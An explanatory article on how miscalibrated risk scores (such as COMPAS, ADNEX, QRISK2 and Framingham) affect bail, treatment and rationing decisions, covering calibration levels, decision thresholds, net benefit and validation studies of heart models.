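# Miscalibrated risk scores in high-stakes decisions: bail, medical treatment and the allocation of scarce resources

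## What is a calibrated risk score, and how does it become a decision?

A risk score is a number or category that a statistical model produces to show how likely an event is for a particular person. The event may be a heart attack within ten years, a malignant tumour, a missed court date or a new arrest. Doctors use risk scores to decide whom to treat, judges to decide whom to release before trial, and agencies with too few places to decide who gets one first. Some scores are percentages, and others are points or ranks. COMPAS, a commercial tool that some American judges consult when deciding bail, rates a defendant's likelihood of rearrest on a scale from 1 to 10.

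A risk score affects people only through a rule for acting on it. A common rule is to act if the predicted risk is at or above a fixed value, called the threshold, and not to act otherwise. This works only if the predicted risks match the real ones. If scores are too high, some people whose real risk is below the threshold will get surgery, drugs or a jail cell because their risk was overestimated. Some people who need treatment will go without it if scores are too low.

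### Ranking people and stating their risk

Statisticians judge a risk score on two properties, discrimination and calibration, and a score can have either one without the other. Discrimination is how well the score ranks people who will have the event above people who will not. The usual measure is the AUC, or "area under the curve". *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen person who goes on to have the event has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not. A score that carries no information has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1. Calibration is agreement between predicted and observed risk. If a score is calibrated, about 20 in 100 of the people it gives a 20% risk have the event.

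The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, not their size. A hypothetical population of 300 people shows how much the AUC doesn't measure.

| Predicted risk | People | People who have the event | Prediction after doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 10 | 20% |
| 20% | 100 | 20 | 40% |
| 40% | 100 | 40 | 80% |

Seventy of the 300 people have the event, so the base rate (the share of a population that has the event) is 23%. The original predictions match the observed rates exactly. The AUC is calculated by pairing each of the 70 people who have the event with each of the 230 who don't, which makes 16,100 pairs. The person with the event has the higher score in 8,600 pairs, and the two scores are tied in 4,900. Each tie counts as half, so the AUC is (8,600 + 2,450) / 16,100, or 0.69.

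Doubling every prediction doesn't change the order of any pair, so the AUC is still 0.69. But the average prediction is now 47%, twice the base rate, and people with a stated risk of 80% have the event 40% of the time. A hospital that treats everyone at 30% or above would treat 100 people using the original scores and 200 using the doubled scores. The extra 100 people have a real risk of 20%.

Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, make the same point with a working model. ADNEX estimates, before surgery, the probability that a woman's ovarian tumour is malignant. Divide all its outputs by 100, and even a woman at extreme risk would fall below any sensible cut-off for the more extensive operation, yet the AUC would not move. The real ADNEX shows a milder version of the same split. In a test on 894 women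 it ranked them very well, with an AUC of 0.91, and still suffered from underestimation, meaning predicted risks lower than the observed rates: 23% more women had malignant tumours than the predictions added up to. (Overestimation is the reverse.)

Once a threshold turns the score into a yes or a no, the answer can be wrong in two ways. A false positive is a person who is flagged but does not have the event, and a false negative is a person who has the event but is not flagged. With a threshold of 10%, ADNEX flagged 578 of the 894 women. Of those flagged, 414 had a malignant tumour and 164 were false positives. The 316 women below the threshold included 20 false negatives.

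Writers on algorithmic fairness often use "calibration" in a second sense, which causes confusion. They mean only that a given score goes with the same event rate in every group, whatever that rate is. Corbett-Davies and Goel use the word this way, and they point out that a score that ranked everybody backwards could still be calibrated in this sense. This is different from requiring the stated number to match the observed rate. A COMPAS score of 8 does not state a probability, so nobody can check it against the observed rate until someone assigns it one.

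### Four levels of calibration

The plain definition of calibration, that 20 in 100 people given a 20% risk have the outcome, is only one of several standards a tester might apply. In *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined* (2016), Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues set out four increasingly strict levels: mean, weak, moderate and strong.

Mean calibration requires only that the average predicted risk equal the overall event rate. A model that assigns every patient that rate meets the requirement, even though its predictions don't distinguish high-risk patients from low-risk ones.

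Weak calibration adds a check on the spread of the predictions. The tester takes data on new people and fits an equation with two unknowns:

log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds of the predicted risk

The odds of a risk p are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. A calibration test fits the equation log-odds of real risk = a + b × log-odds of stated risk. The best-fitting b is the calibration slope, which is ideally 1. The calibration intercept is the best-fitting a when b is fixed at 1, and it is ideally 0. A positive intercept means the score underestimates risk on average, and a negative one means it overestimates. ADNEX had an intercept of 0.81 in the test on 894 women, so the real odds were about 2.25 times the stated odds, and a stated risk of 10% corresponded to a real risk of roughly 20%.

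A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low. If the slope is 0.5 and a is 0, a stated 90% corresponds to an actual 75%, and a stated 10% to an actual 25%. A slope above 1 means that the predictions are too close to the base rate. A model's predictions can be wrong in both level and spread. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a model for obstructive coronary artery disease that had an intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63 on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, so its predictions were too high on average and too spread out.

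This level is called weak partly because standard fitting methods automatically produce an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 on the data used to build the model, no matter how badly the model misdescribes the effect of a predictor. The 2016 paper simulates a case in which risk rises with the logarithm of a biomarker but the model uses the raw value. On the 10,000 simulated patients used to build the model, the intercept and slope were perfect, but the predictions were wrong over parts of their range.

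A test of moderate calibration exposes that kind of error. Moderate calibration is what people ordinarily mean by calibration, that among people with the same predicted risk, the event rate equals that risk. The test uses a calibration curve, which plots predicted risk on the horizontal axis against the observed share of events on the vertical axis. A moderately calibrated model's curve follows the diagonal. The model overestimates risk where the curve is below the diagonal, because fewer people have the event than predicted, and underestimates it where the curve is above. A curve flatter than the diagonal, above it at low predicted risks and below it at high ones, means the predictions are too extreme. ADNEX's curve lay almost entirely above the diagonal.

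Testers draw these curves either by sorting people into groups, often ten of equal size, or by smoothing. Grouping can hide errors, because people with quite different predictions can land in the same group and their errors may cancel. Both methods need a large sample. Van Calster and colleagues recommended in 2016 at least 200 people with the event and 200 without, since a curve from a smaller sample can depart from the diagonal even when the model is well calibrated.

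Strong calibration requires the predicted risk to equal the event rate for every combination of predictor values. For example, a model that uses age as a predictor might assign a 20% risk to 100 people, half of them older with a real risk of 30% and half younger with a real risk of 10%. The prediction is moderately calibrated because 20 of the 100 have the event, but it is not strongly calibrated because 20% is the wrong risk for every one of them. *Accuracy Is Not Risk* (2026) states formally that calibration concerns groups of patients who receive the same output and guarantees nothing about one patient's own risk.

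So a patient would want strong calibration, but Van Calster and colleagues place it "in utopia", and their simulations show why. Their models had four predictors with three possible values each, giving 81 kinds of patient. The form of the model was exactly right, an advantage no real researcher has. With 100 patients in the test data, many of the 81 kinds had only one patient, so the observed event rate could only be 0 or 1. With 10,000 patients to build the model and another 10,000 to test it, the 81 rates still missed the diagonal, where observed rates equal predicted risks. They came close to it only with ten million patients in each set.

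Strong calibration is hard to achieve with real data. The true form of the relationship is unknown, fitted models tend to overfit (they pick up noise in the data along with the pattern), the model would have to get every interaction between predictors right, and clinics measure the predictors with error. Even one continuous predictor, such as blood pressure, makes a full check impossible. The 2016 paper also calls the pursuit of strong calibration counter-productive because it encourages researchers to build complicated models that overfit. Simulation is the natural way to study strong calibration, since the researcher knows each patient's true risk. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) uses simulation to grade models on the four levels, but it only approximates the strong level.

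### From a probability to a threshold

Suppose that acting gains an amount B for a person who will have the event and costs an amount C for a person who will not, both compared with doing nothing. For someone whose risk is p, acting yields on average

pB − (1 − p)C.

This is zero or more when pB ≥ (1 − p)C. Collecting the terms in p gives the rule: act when

p ≥ C/(B + C).

A threshold of 20% therefore means that B is four times C, so one true positive is worth four false positives. If five people each have a risk of 20%, on average one gains 4 and the other four lose 1 each, so the gains and losses from acting on all five cancel out. At any higher risk, acting produces a net gain on average.

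The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer introduced this reasoning to medicine in 1975. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) restates it, defining the benefit, B, as the difference that treatment makes to a patient who has the disease and the harm, H, as the difference it makes to a patient who doesn't. The threshold is then 1/(1 + B/H), which is the formula above in different notation.

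Pauker and Kassirer considered a patient who may already have a disease. Many scores instead predict an event that the treatment is supposed to prevent, and Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn that a careless user of such a score counts the event twice, once in the probability and once in the value of the outcomes. For these scores they derive a different-looking threshold, which is the harm of the treatment divided by the proportion of events that it prevents. If a drug prevents a quarter of heart attacks, and its side effects are as bad as one hundredth of a heart attack, the threshold is 0.01/0.25, or 4%. The general formula gives the same answer provided that B is net of the side effects, which affect everybody who takes the drug (B is then 0.24 and C is 0.01).

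Corbett-Davies and Goel treat bail the same way. Detention does harm whether or not the defendant would have committed a crime, so the risk threshold for detention is the harm of detention divided by the benefit of preventing the crime. If preventing the crime does twice as much good as detention does harm, the threshold is 50%.

### Why the prediction can stand in for the risk

The formula uses p, the rate at which the event actually happens, but a judge or a doctor has only the prediction. Calibration allows them to substitute the prediction for p.

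Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, illustrates this with rain. If being caught in the rain without an umbrella is three times as bad as carrying one on a dry day, it makes sense to take the umbrella when the chance of rain exceeds 25%. Someone who minds getting wet more, or minds carrying things less, has a lower threshold. If it rains on 10% of the days with a forecast of 10%, on 20% of the days with a forecast of 20%, and so on, each person can apply their own threshold to the same forecast, without the forecaster knowing their preferences, and no other cut-off would serve them better over the whole run of days.

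When scores are miscalibrated, decision-makers can apply the wrong threshold without noticing. For example, a hospital might choose a threshold of 20% because it considers one true positive worth four false positives. If it applies that threshold to the doubled scores, it acts on everyone with a real risk of 10% or more, as though one true positive were worth nine false positives, a trade-off nobody chose. Long (2020) observes in *Fairness in machine learning* that, in general, using a miscalibrated score is equivalent to using a calibrated one with a different threshold, which the decision-maker has not seen and might well reject.

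Moderate calibration, which means that people with the same prediction have an event rate equal to that prediction, is enough for this purpose. Hoessly (2026) gives the argument in *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none*. The rule flags people whose predictions are at least the threshold, t. The event rate in the flagged group is an average of those predictions, so it is also at least t, and acting on the group does at least as well as acting on nobody. By the same reasoning, the people below the threshold have an event rate below t, so not acting on them does at least as well as acting on everybody. Van Calster and colleagues had already proved the result in 2016 in terms of net benefit, which weighs true positives against false positives at the rate the threshold implies.

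Moderate calibration guarantees only that decisions made with the score will be no worse, on average over the whole population, than decisions made without it. A subgroup can still do worse than it would have done without the score. Stronger calibration can also improve decisions further, as it did in the 2016 simulations, where a strongly calibrated model led to better decisions than a moderately calibrated one. Moderate calibration isn't strictly necessary for good decisions, however. Hoessly gives the example of a model that predicts 80% for people whose risk is 90%, and 20% for people whose risk is 10%. Every prediction is wrong, but any threshold between 20% and 80% puts everyone on the correct side. The guarantee also assumes that a person's risk determines how much they would gain from the action. van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show that a model can remain well calibrated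 after doctors start to use it and still make patients' outcomes worse, because it leads to bad treatment decisions.

Höltgen reports Perdomo and Recht's view that calibration is useful for communication, because it gives everyone a shared reading of the numbers, but does not mean much beyond that. They have a point. A forecaster who announces the base rate of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast can't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. Discrimination allows different decisions for different people. Höltgen answers that, between two scores that discriminate equally well, the calibrated one leads to better decisions. This seems right for any institution that acts at a fixed threshold, because miscalibration can put the cutoff in the wrong place even when the score ranks people well.

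### Why no model supplies the threshold

The derivation doesn't determine the values of B and C. Data can inform them, for instance by showing how often an operation causes complications, but how bad a complication is compared with a missed cancer is a value judgement. Long calls thresholds value-laden for this reason. The worse a decision-maker thinks false positives are compared with false negatives, the higher the threshold should be.

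The thresholds in use imply very different trade-offs between unnecessary treatment and missed cases. For ADNEX the common recommendation is 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each one that a woman with a malignant tumour needs. But Van Calster and colleagues report that clinicians from different countries considered thresholds from 5% to 40% reasonable, which means accepting anywhere from nineteen false positives for each true positive down to three for every two. The suggested starting point for prescribing statins, drugs that lower cholesterol, is a cardiovascular risk of 7.5%. According to *Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers*, this implies that missing a person who will have the event is about 12 times as bad as treating one who will not. Patients may disagree with that weighting, and with each other. *The continuous net benefit* replaces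 the single cut-off for statins with a spread of thresholds across the population, because the drug reduces risk by different amounts in different people and some patients mind the harms of preventive treatment more than others do.

Software can choose a cut-off from data alone, usually by maximising some statistic. This still involves a value judgement, but one that nobody has discussed. One popular statistic is the Youden index, which is the share of people with the event that the score flags, plus the share of people without it that the score does not flag, minus 1. Van Calster and colleagues object that maximising this index treats the two shares as equally important, which they almost never are in medicine, and that it amounts to setting the cut-off at the base rate.

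The framework is even harder to apply in criminal justice. Long notes that needless detention arguably violates a person's rights as well as harming them, and that there is no settled way to weigh a risk of violating rights against a risk of harm. A jailed defendant's family and neighbours also suffer from the detention, and other people suffer from the crimes of those whom judges release. Expected value is only one view of how to decide in such cases. The legal scholar Sandra Mayson asks in *Dangerous Defendants* what statistical risk of future crime justifies even short-term detention, "if any does". Using the law's own cost-benefit terms, Stevenson and Mayson (2022) later found in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty* that even a brief time in jail is so harmful that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could outweigh it. They concluded that no existing risk assessment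 tool can identify people who meet that standard. If they are right, many detention thresholds would be too low even if every score were perfectly calibrated.

### A fixed threshold and a fixed number of places

All of this assumes that the institution can act on everyone who crosses the threshold, which it often cannot. Corbett-Davies and Goel list limited resources among the cases where a simple threshold fails, and give the example of a lender with more qualified borrowers than money to lend. The institution then typically works down the ranked list until its resources run out, and that point becomes the cut-off.

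A cut-off of that kind reflects supply. With 100 places for the 300 people in the table, those at 40% get in and those at 20% do not, even if everyone agrees that a true positive is worth nine false positives and that all 300 should therefore have a place. Doubling every score doesn't change who gets in, because the same 100 people are still at the top, whereas under a fixed threshold of 30% it brought in 100 more. A hospital that rations by rank can therefore tolerate a uniform error that would badly mislead a hospital that treats by threshold. But errors that inflate some people's scores more than others' change the order of the queue.

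## When is a wrong score worse than no score?

Some miscalibration is unavoidable in practice, and a score with slightly wrong numbers can still improve decisions. To find out whether it does, a hospital or court can compare decisions based on the score with two policies that need no score: acting on everyone and acting on no one. If the score leads to worse decisions than the better of these two policies, the institution would do better to ignore it.

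### Net benefit and its two baselines

Statisticians usually make this comparison with a measure called net benefit. For a threshold t, it is

net benefit = (true positives − false positives × t/(1 − t)) / number of people.

In *Assessing the Clinical Impact of Risk Prediction Models With Decision Curves* (2016), Kerr, Brown and colleagues derive net benefit by adding up the benefit, B, of each true positive, subtracting the harm, C, of each false positive, and dividing the total by B, so that the unit is one true positive. Each false positive then subtracts C/B, which equals t/(1 − t) at a risk threshold of t, or a quarter at a threshold of 20%. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (2019), Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg explain that a net benefit of 0.07 is as good as flagging 7 people in every 100 who will have the event, with no false positives.

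Acting on no one has a net benefit of zero at every threshold. Acting on everyone has a positive net benefit if the threshold is below the base rate and a negative one if it is above. So a score has to beat acting on everyone at thresholds below the base rate, and acting on no one at thresholds above it.

An example with 1,000 people shows how a score can do worse than each baseline. Suppose 600 have a real risk of 5%, 300 have a risk of 15% and 100 have a risk of 30%. On average, 105 people will have the event (30, 45 and 30 from the three groups), so the base rate is 10.5%. The table compares correct scores with scores that are 1.5 times the real risk and scores that are half the real risk.

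| Policy | Treated at a 20% threshold | Net benefit | Treated at an 8% threshold | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat no one | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Treat everyone | 1,000 | −0.119 | 1,000 | 0.027 |
| Use correct scores | 100 | 0.0125 | 400 | 0.047 |
| Use scores 50% too high | 400 | −0.006 | 400 | 0.047 |
| Use halved scores | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0.024 |

With correct scores and a treatment threshold of 20%, a hospital treats the 100 people out of 1,000 whose risk is 30%. Of these, 30 are true positives and 70 are false positives. At this threshold, a false positive counts a quarter as much as a true positive, so the net benefit is (30 − 17.5)/1,000, or 0.0125. If the scores are 50% too high, the 300 people whose risk is 15% get a score of 22.5%, and the hospital treats them too. There are then 75 true positives and 325 false positives. The net benefit falls to (75 − 81.25)/1,000, or about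 −0.006, which is worse than the zero net benefit of treating no one.

At a threshold of 8%, the danger is underestimation. If the scores are half the true risk, people with a 15% risk score 7.5%, just below the threshold, so the hospital treats only 100 people when it should treat 400. Its net benefit is 0.024, compared with 0.027 if it had treated everyone.

All three versions of the score rank the 1,000 people in the same order, with an AUC of 0.70.

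The differences in net benefit look tiny partly because net benefit can never exceed the base rate, which is 0.105 here. Where treating everyone is the normal practice, Vickers and colleagues recommend converting the difference into unnecessary treatments avoided. At the 8% threshold, compared with treating everyone, using the correct scores is equivalent to giving 225 fewer unnecessary treatments per 1,000 people with no extra missed events. Using the halved scores is equivalent to giving about 38 more.

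Since people disagree about thresholds, researchers often plot net benefit across a range of them. This plot, called a decision curve, includes a line for each baseline. A score is worth using if its curve is the highest across all the thresholds that a reasonable doctor or patient might hold. Kerr and colleagues warn against picking the threshold at which the curve peaks. Decision curves usually fall from left to right, so this method favours low thresholds, and the data behind the curve don't include the harms and benefits of treatment.

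Van Calster and Vickers's 2015 simulation study, *Calibration of risk prediction models*, calls a model clinically harmful at a given threshold if its net benefit there is lower than that of either baseline. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (Rothblum and Yona, 2022) calls a model harmful if this happens at even one threshold. The first definition is more useful to an institution that has already chosen a threshold, because harm at 60% is irrelevant to a hospital that treats at 10%.

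Without a score, doctors and judges use their own judgement, and they rarely treat or detain everybody or nobody. A score that beats both baselines could therefore still be worse than the judgement it replaces. Beating both is only a minimum requirement, because neither baseline uses any information about the individual.

### Which errors do harm

Hoessly shows that a score beats acting on no one exactly when the event rate among the people it flags is above the threshold, and beats acting on everyone exactly when the event rate among the people it does not flag is below the threshold. In the example, the scores that are 50% too high flag 400 people at the 20% threshold, and 75 of them have the event. That is 18.75%, which is below the threshold, so using these scores is worse than treating no one. The halved scores leave 900 people untreated at the 8% threshold, and 75 of them have the event.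 That is 8.3%, which is above the threshold, so using these scores is worse than treating everyone.

The same check works for a plain yes-or-no test. Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models, molecular markers*, imagine 100 men whose blood tests suggest prostate cancer. Urologists would normally send them all for a biopsy. Twenty-five have an aggressive cancer. A new marker picks out 72 of the men, including 22 of the 25. Using it would spare the other 28 an unpleasant procedure, but 3 of them (10.7%) have an aggressive cancer. For a doctor who would do up to ten biopsies to find one such cancer (a threshold of 10%), using the marker is slightly worse than doing a biopsy on everyone, but for a doctor with a threshold of 20%, it is better.

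Hoessly's conditions also explain why overestimating risk can do harm only at thresholds above the base rate, and underestimating it only at thresholds below. If a score overestimates everyone's risk, anyone it places below the threshold has a real risk that is lower still. Leaving them out is correct, so the score can't do worse than acting on everyone. When the threshold is below the base rate, acting on everyone is the better baseline, so the score does no harm. When the threshold is above the base rate, acting on no one is the better baseline, and the score can do worse than that by flagging people whose real risk is below the threshold. The same reasoning applies in reverse to underestimation.

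In the table, errors on the safe side either have no effect or waste the score's benefit. Scores that are 50% too high change nothing at the 8% threshold. Halved scores flag nobody at the 20% threshold, so the hospital misses the 0.0125 it could have gained, but it is no worse off than it would be without the score.

### Why the distance from the threshold matters

An error changes a decision only if it moves someone across the threshold. Suppose the score gave the 100 people whose risk is 30% a risk of 90%. This error of 60 percentage points would not change their treatment at a threshold of 8% or 20%, because the hospital would treat them anyway, though it might frighten them or distort other decisions they base on the number. Now suppose the score gave the 600 people whose risk is 5% a risk of 8%. This error is only three percentage points, but at the 8% threshold the hospital would treat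 all 600, and its net benefit would fall from 0.047 to 0.027, the same as if it had no score.

The harm from a wrong decision depends on the person's real risk. If the hospital treats someone by mistake, the harm equals the loss of (t − real risk)/(1 − t) true positives, where t is the threshold. For the 300 people at 15% and a threshold of 20%, that is 0.05/0.8 each, or 18.75 true positives in total, which accounts for the whole drop from 0.0125 to −0.006. If the threshold were 16%, treating the same 300 people would lose only about 3.6 true positives, because their real risk would be just below the threshold. So a small error near the threshold does serious damage when it changes the decision for many people, or when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other.

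Rothblum and Yona give an extreme example of lopsided stakes. Suppose everybody has a real risk of 95%, the score says 100%, and the threshold is 99%, which means one false positive is as bad as 99 true positives are good. The score flags everyone. Out of every 100 people, 95 are true positives and 5 are false positives, so the net result is 95 − (5 × 99) = −400, a loss equivalent to four true positives per person. A five-point error, which would look excellent on most calibration plots, has caused a large loss. They then ask whether a decision-maker who doubts a score should apply a different threshold to it.

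An overall measure of calibration, such as a calibration intercept or an average error, is therefore a poor guide to whether a score is safe to use, because it includes errors that don't change any decision. Safety depends on the calibration curve near the decision threshold and on how many people have scores in that range.

### The 2015 simulation

Van Calster and Vickers examined these effects in simulated populations of 500,000 people, with event rates of 1%, 20% and 70%. Each person had a single predictor value, which was higher on average in people who would have the event. The researchers varied the size of that difference to produce scores with AUCs from 0.57 (barely better than chance) to 0.998 (nearly perfect).

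They calculated everybody's true risks and then made them too high, too low, too extreme or too close to the base rate, none of which changed the AUC. The largest shifts up or down changed the odds by a factor of about seven, and the calibration slopes ranged from 0.25 (far too extreme) to 2 (much too moderate).

Miscalibration always reduced net benefit and sometimes did outright harm. Scores that were too high did harm at a range of thresholds above the event rate, and scores that were too low did so at a range below it. Scores that were too extreme did harm in both ranges, because they overstate high risks and understate low ones. The same happens in the population of 1,000 if its three groups are given scores of 1%, 21% and 36%. These scores are calibrated on average, since the mean prediction is still exactly 10.5%, but using them is worse than treating no one at a threshold of 20% and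 worse than treating everyone at a threshold of 4%.

Scores that were too moderate lost some of their benefit but never did harm. If predictions are too close to the base rate, anyone who scores above a high threshold has an even higher real risk, and anyone who scores below a low threshold has an even lower one. At worst, such scores fail to separate people. With scores of 9%, 12% and 15% for the three groups, the hospital would treat no one at the 20% threshold and everyone at the 8% threshold, which is the better baseline in each case. This seems a good reason to prefer moderate predictions when there isn't much data, since a small sample tends to produce predictions that are too extreme.

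Better discrimination reduced the harm from miscalibration, because a score that separates people well leaves fewer of them near the threshold, where an error could move them across. Net benefit was also less sensitive to miscalibration at thresholds close to the event rate. But better discrimination did not make up for bad calibration. In a second set of simulations, Van Calster and Vickers added a new marker to a well-calibrated model, which raised its AUC from 0.76 to 0.79. The new model could still be worse than the old one at thresholds above the event rate if it overestimated risk, or at thresholds below the event rate if it underestimated risk.

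The simulations show where harm can occur, but finding out how often it does requires real scores. Van Calster and Vickers point to several that fit the pattern. In a Canadian-led comparison of prostate cancer calculators, 40.7% of the men had cancer. Below that rate, the Sunnybrook calculator underestimated risk and was harmful at some thresholds, while above it the Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial calculator overestimated risk and was harmful at some thresholds. A version of the Framingham heart score was harmful in British patients at thresholds of about 20% and higher.

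### A harmful model for testicular cancer

Van Calster and Vickers also built a model using data from real patients. After chemotherapy for testicular cancer that has spread, surgeons often remove lymph nodes from the abdomen in case the nodes still contain cancer cells or a tumour called a teratoma. If the nodes contain only benign tissue, the operation does no good. The model estimated the probability of benign tissue from five predictors, including the size of the remaining mass and how much it had shrunk.

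The researchers developed the model on 150 patients from the Norwegian Radium Hospital and tested it on 315 from Indiana University Medical Center. The AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.77, which many people would still call respectable. The calibration slope was 0.53, so the predictions were much too extreme. The patient groups also differed in how many had benign tissue, 52% in Norway and 27% in Indiana.

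This model predicts a good outcome, so acting on a high score means sparing a patient the operation. At thresholds up to 15%, using the model was worse than sparing everyone. At thresholds between 65% and 90%, it was worse than operating on everyone, so patients would have been better off, on average, without the model. The upper range is more worrying because a surgeon with a threshold there thinks that leaving a tumour behind is roughly two to nine times as bad as an unnecessary operation, which seems a reasonable view.

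When Van Calster and Vickers recalibrated the model, the harm disappeared. This is encouraging, but they tested the recalibrated model on the same Indiana patients they had used to recalibrate it, which made the test easier to pass. Only about 85 of those patients had benign tissue, well below the 200 that Van Calster later recommended for drawing a calibration curve, so the exact thresholds are also uncertain.

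### What net benefit leaves out

The formula for net benefit uses one value for the benefit of every true positive and one for the harm of every false positive. Kerr and colleagues state that this assumes everyone who will have the event gains equally from the intervention and everyone else is harmed equally by it. This assumption fails for surgery, because older patients are more likely to die from it.

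Reading the whole population's decision curve at a different threshold for each group can mislead. In an example from Kerr and colleagues, one group has a threshold of 40% and another 60%. The curve gives net benefits of 0.196 for the first group and 0.134 for the second. Calculated separately for each group, they are 0.143 and 0.191, so the curve wrongly suggests that the first group gains more from the score.

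Net benefit can mislead even when two groups share a threshold, because the threshold fixes only the ratio of harm to benefit, and one group may have far more at stake. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Population-Level Decision Curve Analysis May Mislead the Evaluation of Prediction Model Usefulness*, construct a case with two equal groups, in which treating a sick person adds 60 points of quality of life in the first group and 45 in the second. The model's net benefit across both groups is 0.4693, against 0.4667 for treating everyone, so it seems worth using. But average quality of life is very slightly higher if doctors treat everyone, because the model misses more sick people in the first group, who gain more from treatment.

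This reversal can happen only if the score helps one group and harms the other. Wang and colleagues found this pattern in published results for SCORE2, a European heart-risk score, using a 3% threshold they chose for illustration. Among women, using the score to decide whom to treat was better than treating everyone, but among men it was worse, possibly because the score was miscalibrated for them. The score was better overall, but that conclusion would be wrong if cholesterol-lowering treatment worked more than 2.16 times as well in men as in women. The ratio estimated from trials is about 1.87, so the conclusion holds, but narrowly.

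A single total also doesn't show who bears the errors. Hoessly gives an example with 50 men, 50 women and a threshold of 50%, in which the score is moderately calibrated overall and comfortably beats both baselines. Yet the men it flags have an event rate of only 40%, so men would be better off if doctors treated none of them. Women would be better off if doctors treated them all, because even those the score doesn't flag have an event rate of 60%. Rothblum and Yona found a similar problem in real data on 2,159 patients with brain injuries, where a model of the risk of death was well calibrated and did no harm overall but was harmful at some thresholds for patients who had been short of oxygen.

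The zero point also hides inequality between groups. In *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024), Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues point out that treating no one has a net benefit of zero in every group, even though it is much worse for a group in which the disease is common. They propose starting instead from the share of each group that will stay healthy without treatment. On this measure, treating no one scores 0.980 for white people and 0.938 for Asian people in British data on the five-year risk of type 2 diabetes.

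In medicine, the person a false positive might harm is usually also the person a true positive might help, so a patient can weigh the odds and accept the risk. A defendant can't make that choice, because detention harms the defendant and mostly benefits possible victims. Net benefit combines these harms and benefits as if they fell on one person.

Rights are even harder to include in a net benefit calculation. Kerr and colleagues define cost broadly, to include money, time, stress and damage to health, and for a biopsy that covers most of what matters. But suppose a court has a threshold of 50% and jails 100 people, 51 of whom would otherwise have committed a crime. The net benefit is positive because 51 is more than 49. Someone who thinks that jailing the other 49 violates their rights can assign a higher cost to jailing each of them, which raises the threshold. At any finite cost, though,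 enough prevented crimes would still justify jailing them, which a person who believes in such rights may well deny.

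## What does miscalibration do in medical treatment?

British doctors have used two scores, QRISK2-2011 and NICE Framingham, to estimate a patient's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. When researchers tested both on two million patients in the United Kingdom, the scores ranked patients about equally well, with AUCs of 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for Framingham. Anyone choosing by AUC alone would have slightly preferred Framingham, but it overestimated risk, while QRISK2 was well calibrated. Van Calster and colleagues reported in 2019 that, at the traditional treatment threshold of 20%, a doctor using QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and a doctor using Framingham would select 206.

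So in every 1,000 men, Framingham selects at least 96 whose QRISK2 score is below 20%. Treatment can still help these men. If a daily tablet prevents a quarter of cardiovascular events, doctors would have to treat 20 men with a real risk of 20% to prevent one event over ten years, and 33 men with a real risk of 12%. The 20% threshold reflects a judgement that the tablet isn't worth its costs and side effects for the men at 12%, who take it only because the score overstated their risk. Patients are unlikely to notice this kind of overtreatment, because a man who takes the tablets for ten years and never has a heart attack can't know whether he would have had one without them.

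Miscalibrated predictions can also do harm when no treatment threshold is applied. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of couples considering IVF, to whom a model that overestimates the chance of a live birth gives false hope at a stressful time. Treating a couple who already had a good chance of conceiving without IVF also exposes the woman to unnecessary side effects.

### Heart models on new patients

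In *Generalizability of Cardiovascular Disease Clinical Prediction Models*, Gulati, Upshaw and colleagues (2022) tested 104 published models on new patients to find out how common such errors are. They ran 158 tests, using patient records from past clinical trials. Some models were for patients with heart failure or a suspected heart attack, and others were for healthy people at risk of heart disease. The models came from a registry of 1,382 at Tufts Medical Center in Boston. According to *Using Different Data Sets to Test How Well Clinical Prediction Models Work*, the longer report on the same project, 58% of the models in the registry had never been externally validated, meaning tested on people from a place or time other than those used to build the model.

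The median AUC fell from 0.76 on the original patients to 0.64 on the new ones. About half of this loss arose because trials admit a narrow range of patients, and it is harder to rank people who resemble each other. The other half came from errors in the models.

The researchers could check calibration in 132 of the tests. The median calibration slope was 0.64, so the predictions were typically too extreme. The average error was typically half the event rate, which would be five percentage points in a trial where 10% of patients had the event. Calibration slopes were better when the trial patients closely resembled those used to build the model (0.77, against 0.59 when they did not).

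Gulati and colleagues then compared each model's net benefit with that of treating everyone or treating no one, whichever was higher. The table shows how often using the model was worse, both as published and after each of three increasingly thorough corrections.

| Version of the model | Harmful at half the event rate | Harmful at the event rate | Harmful at twice the event rate | Harmful anywhere in this range |
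|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 55% | 8% | 44% | 91% |
| Average risk corrected | 49% | 0% | 40% | 73% |
| Average and spread corrected | 19% | 0% | 20% | 53% |
| All predictor weights re-estimated | 17% | 0% | 22% | 48% |

Models rarely did harm when the risk threshold for treatment equalled the event rate. At that threshold, neither treating everyone nor treating no one has any net benefit, so even a mediocre score can improve on these defaults. Improving on a default is much harder when it is already right for most patients, as when a doctor uses a score to excuse a few low-risk people from a treatment that helps most patients, or to pick out a few high-risk people for a treatment that most don't need. Gulati and colleagues advise using ordinary models only for decisions where the threshold is near the average risk, especially if nobody can update the model for local patients.

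Harm was less common when discrimination was good. Of the tests with an AUC above 0.7, 65% showed harm somewhere in the range, compared with 97% of those below 0.7.

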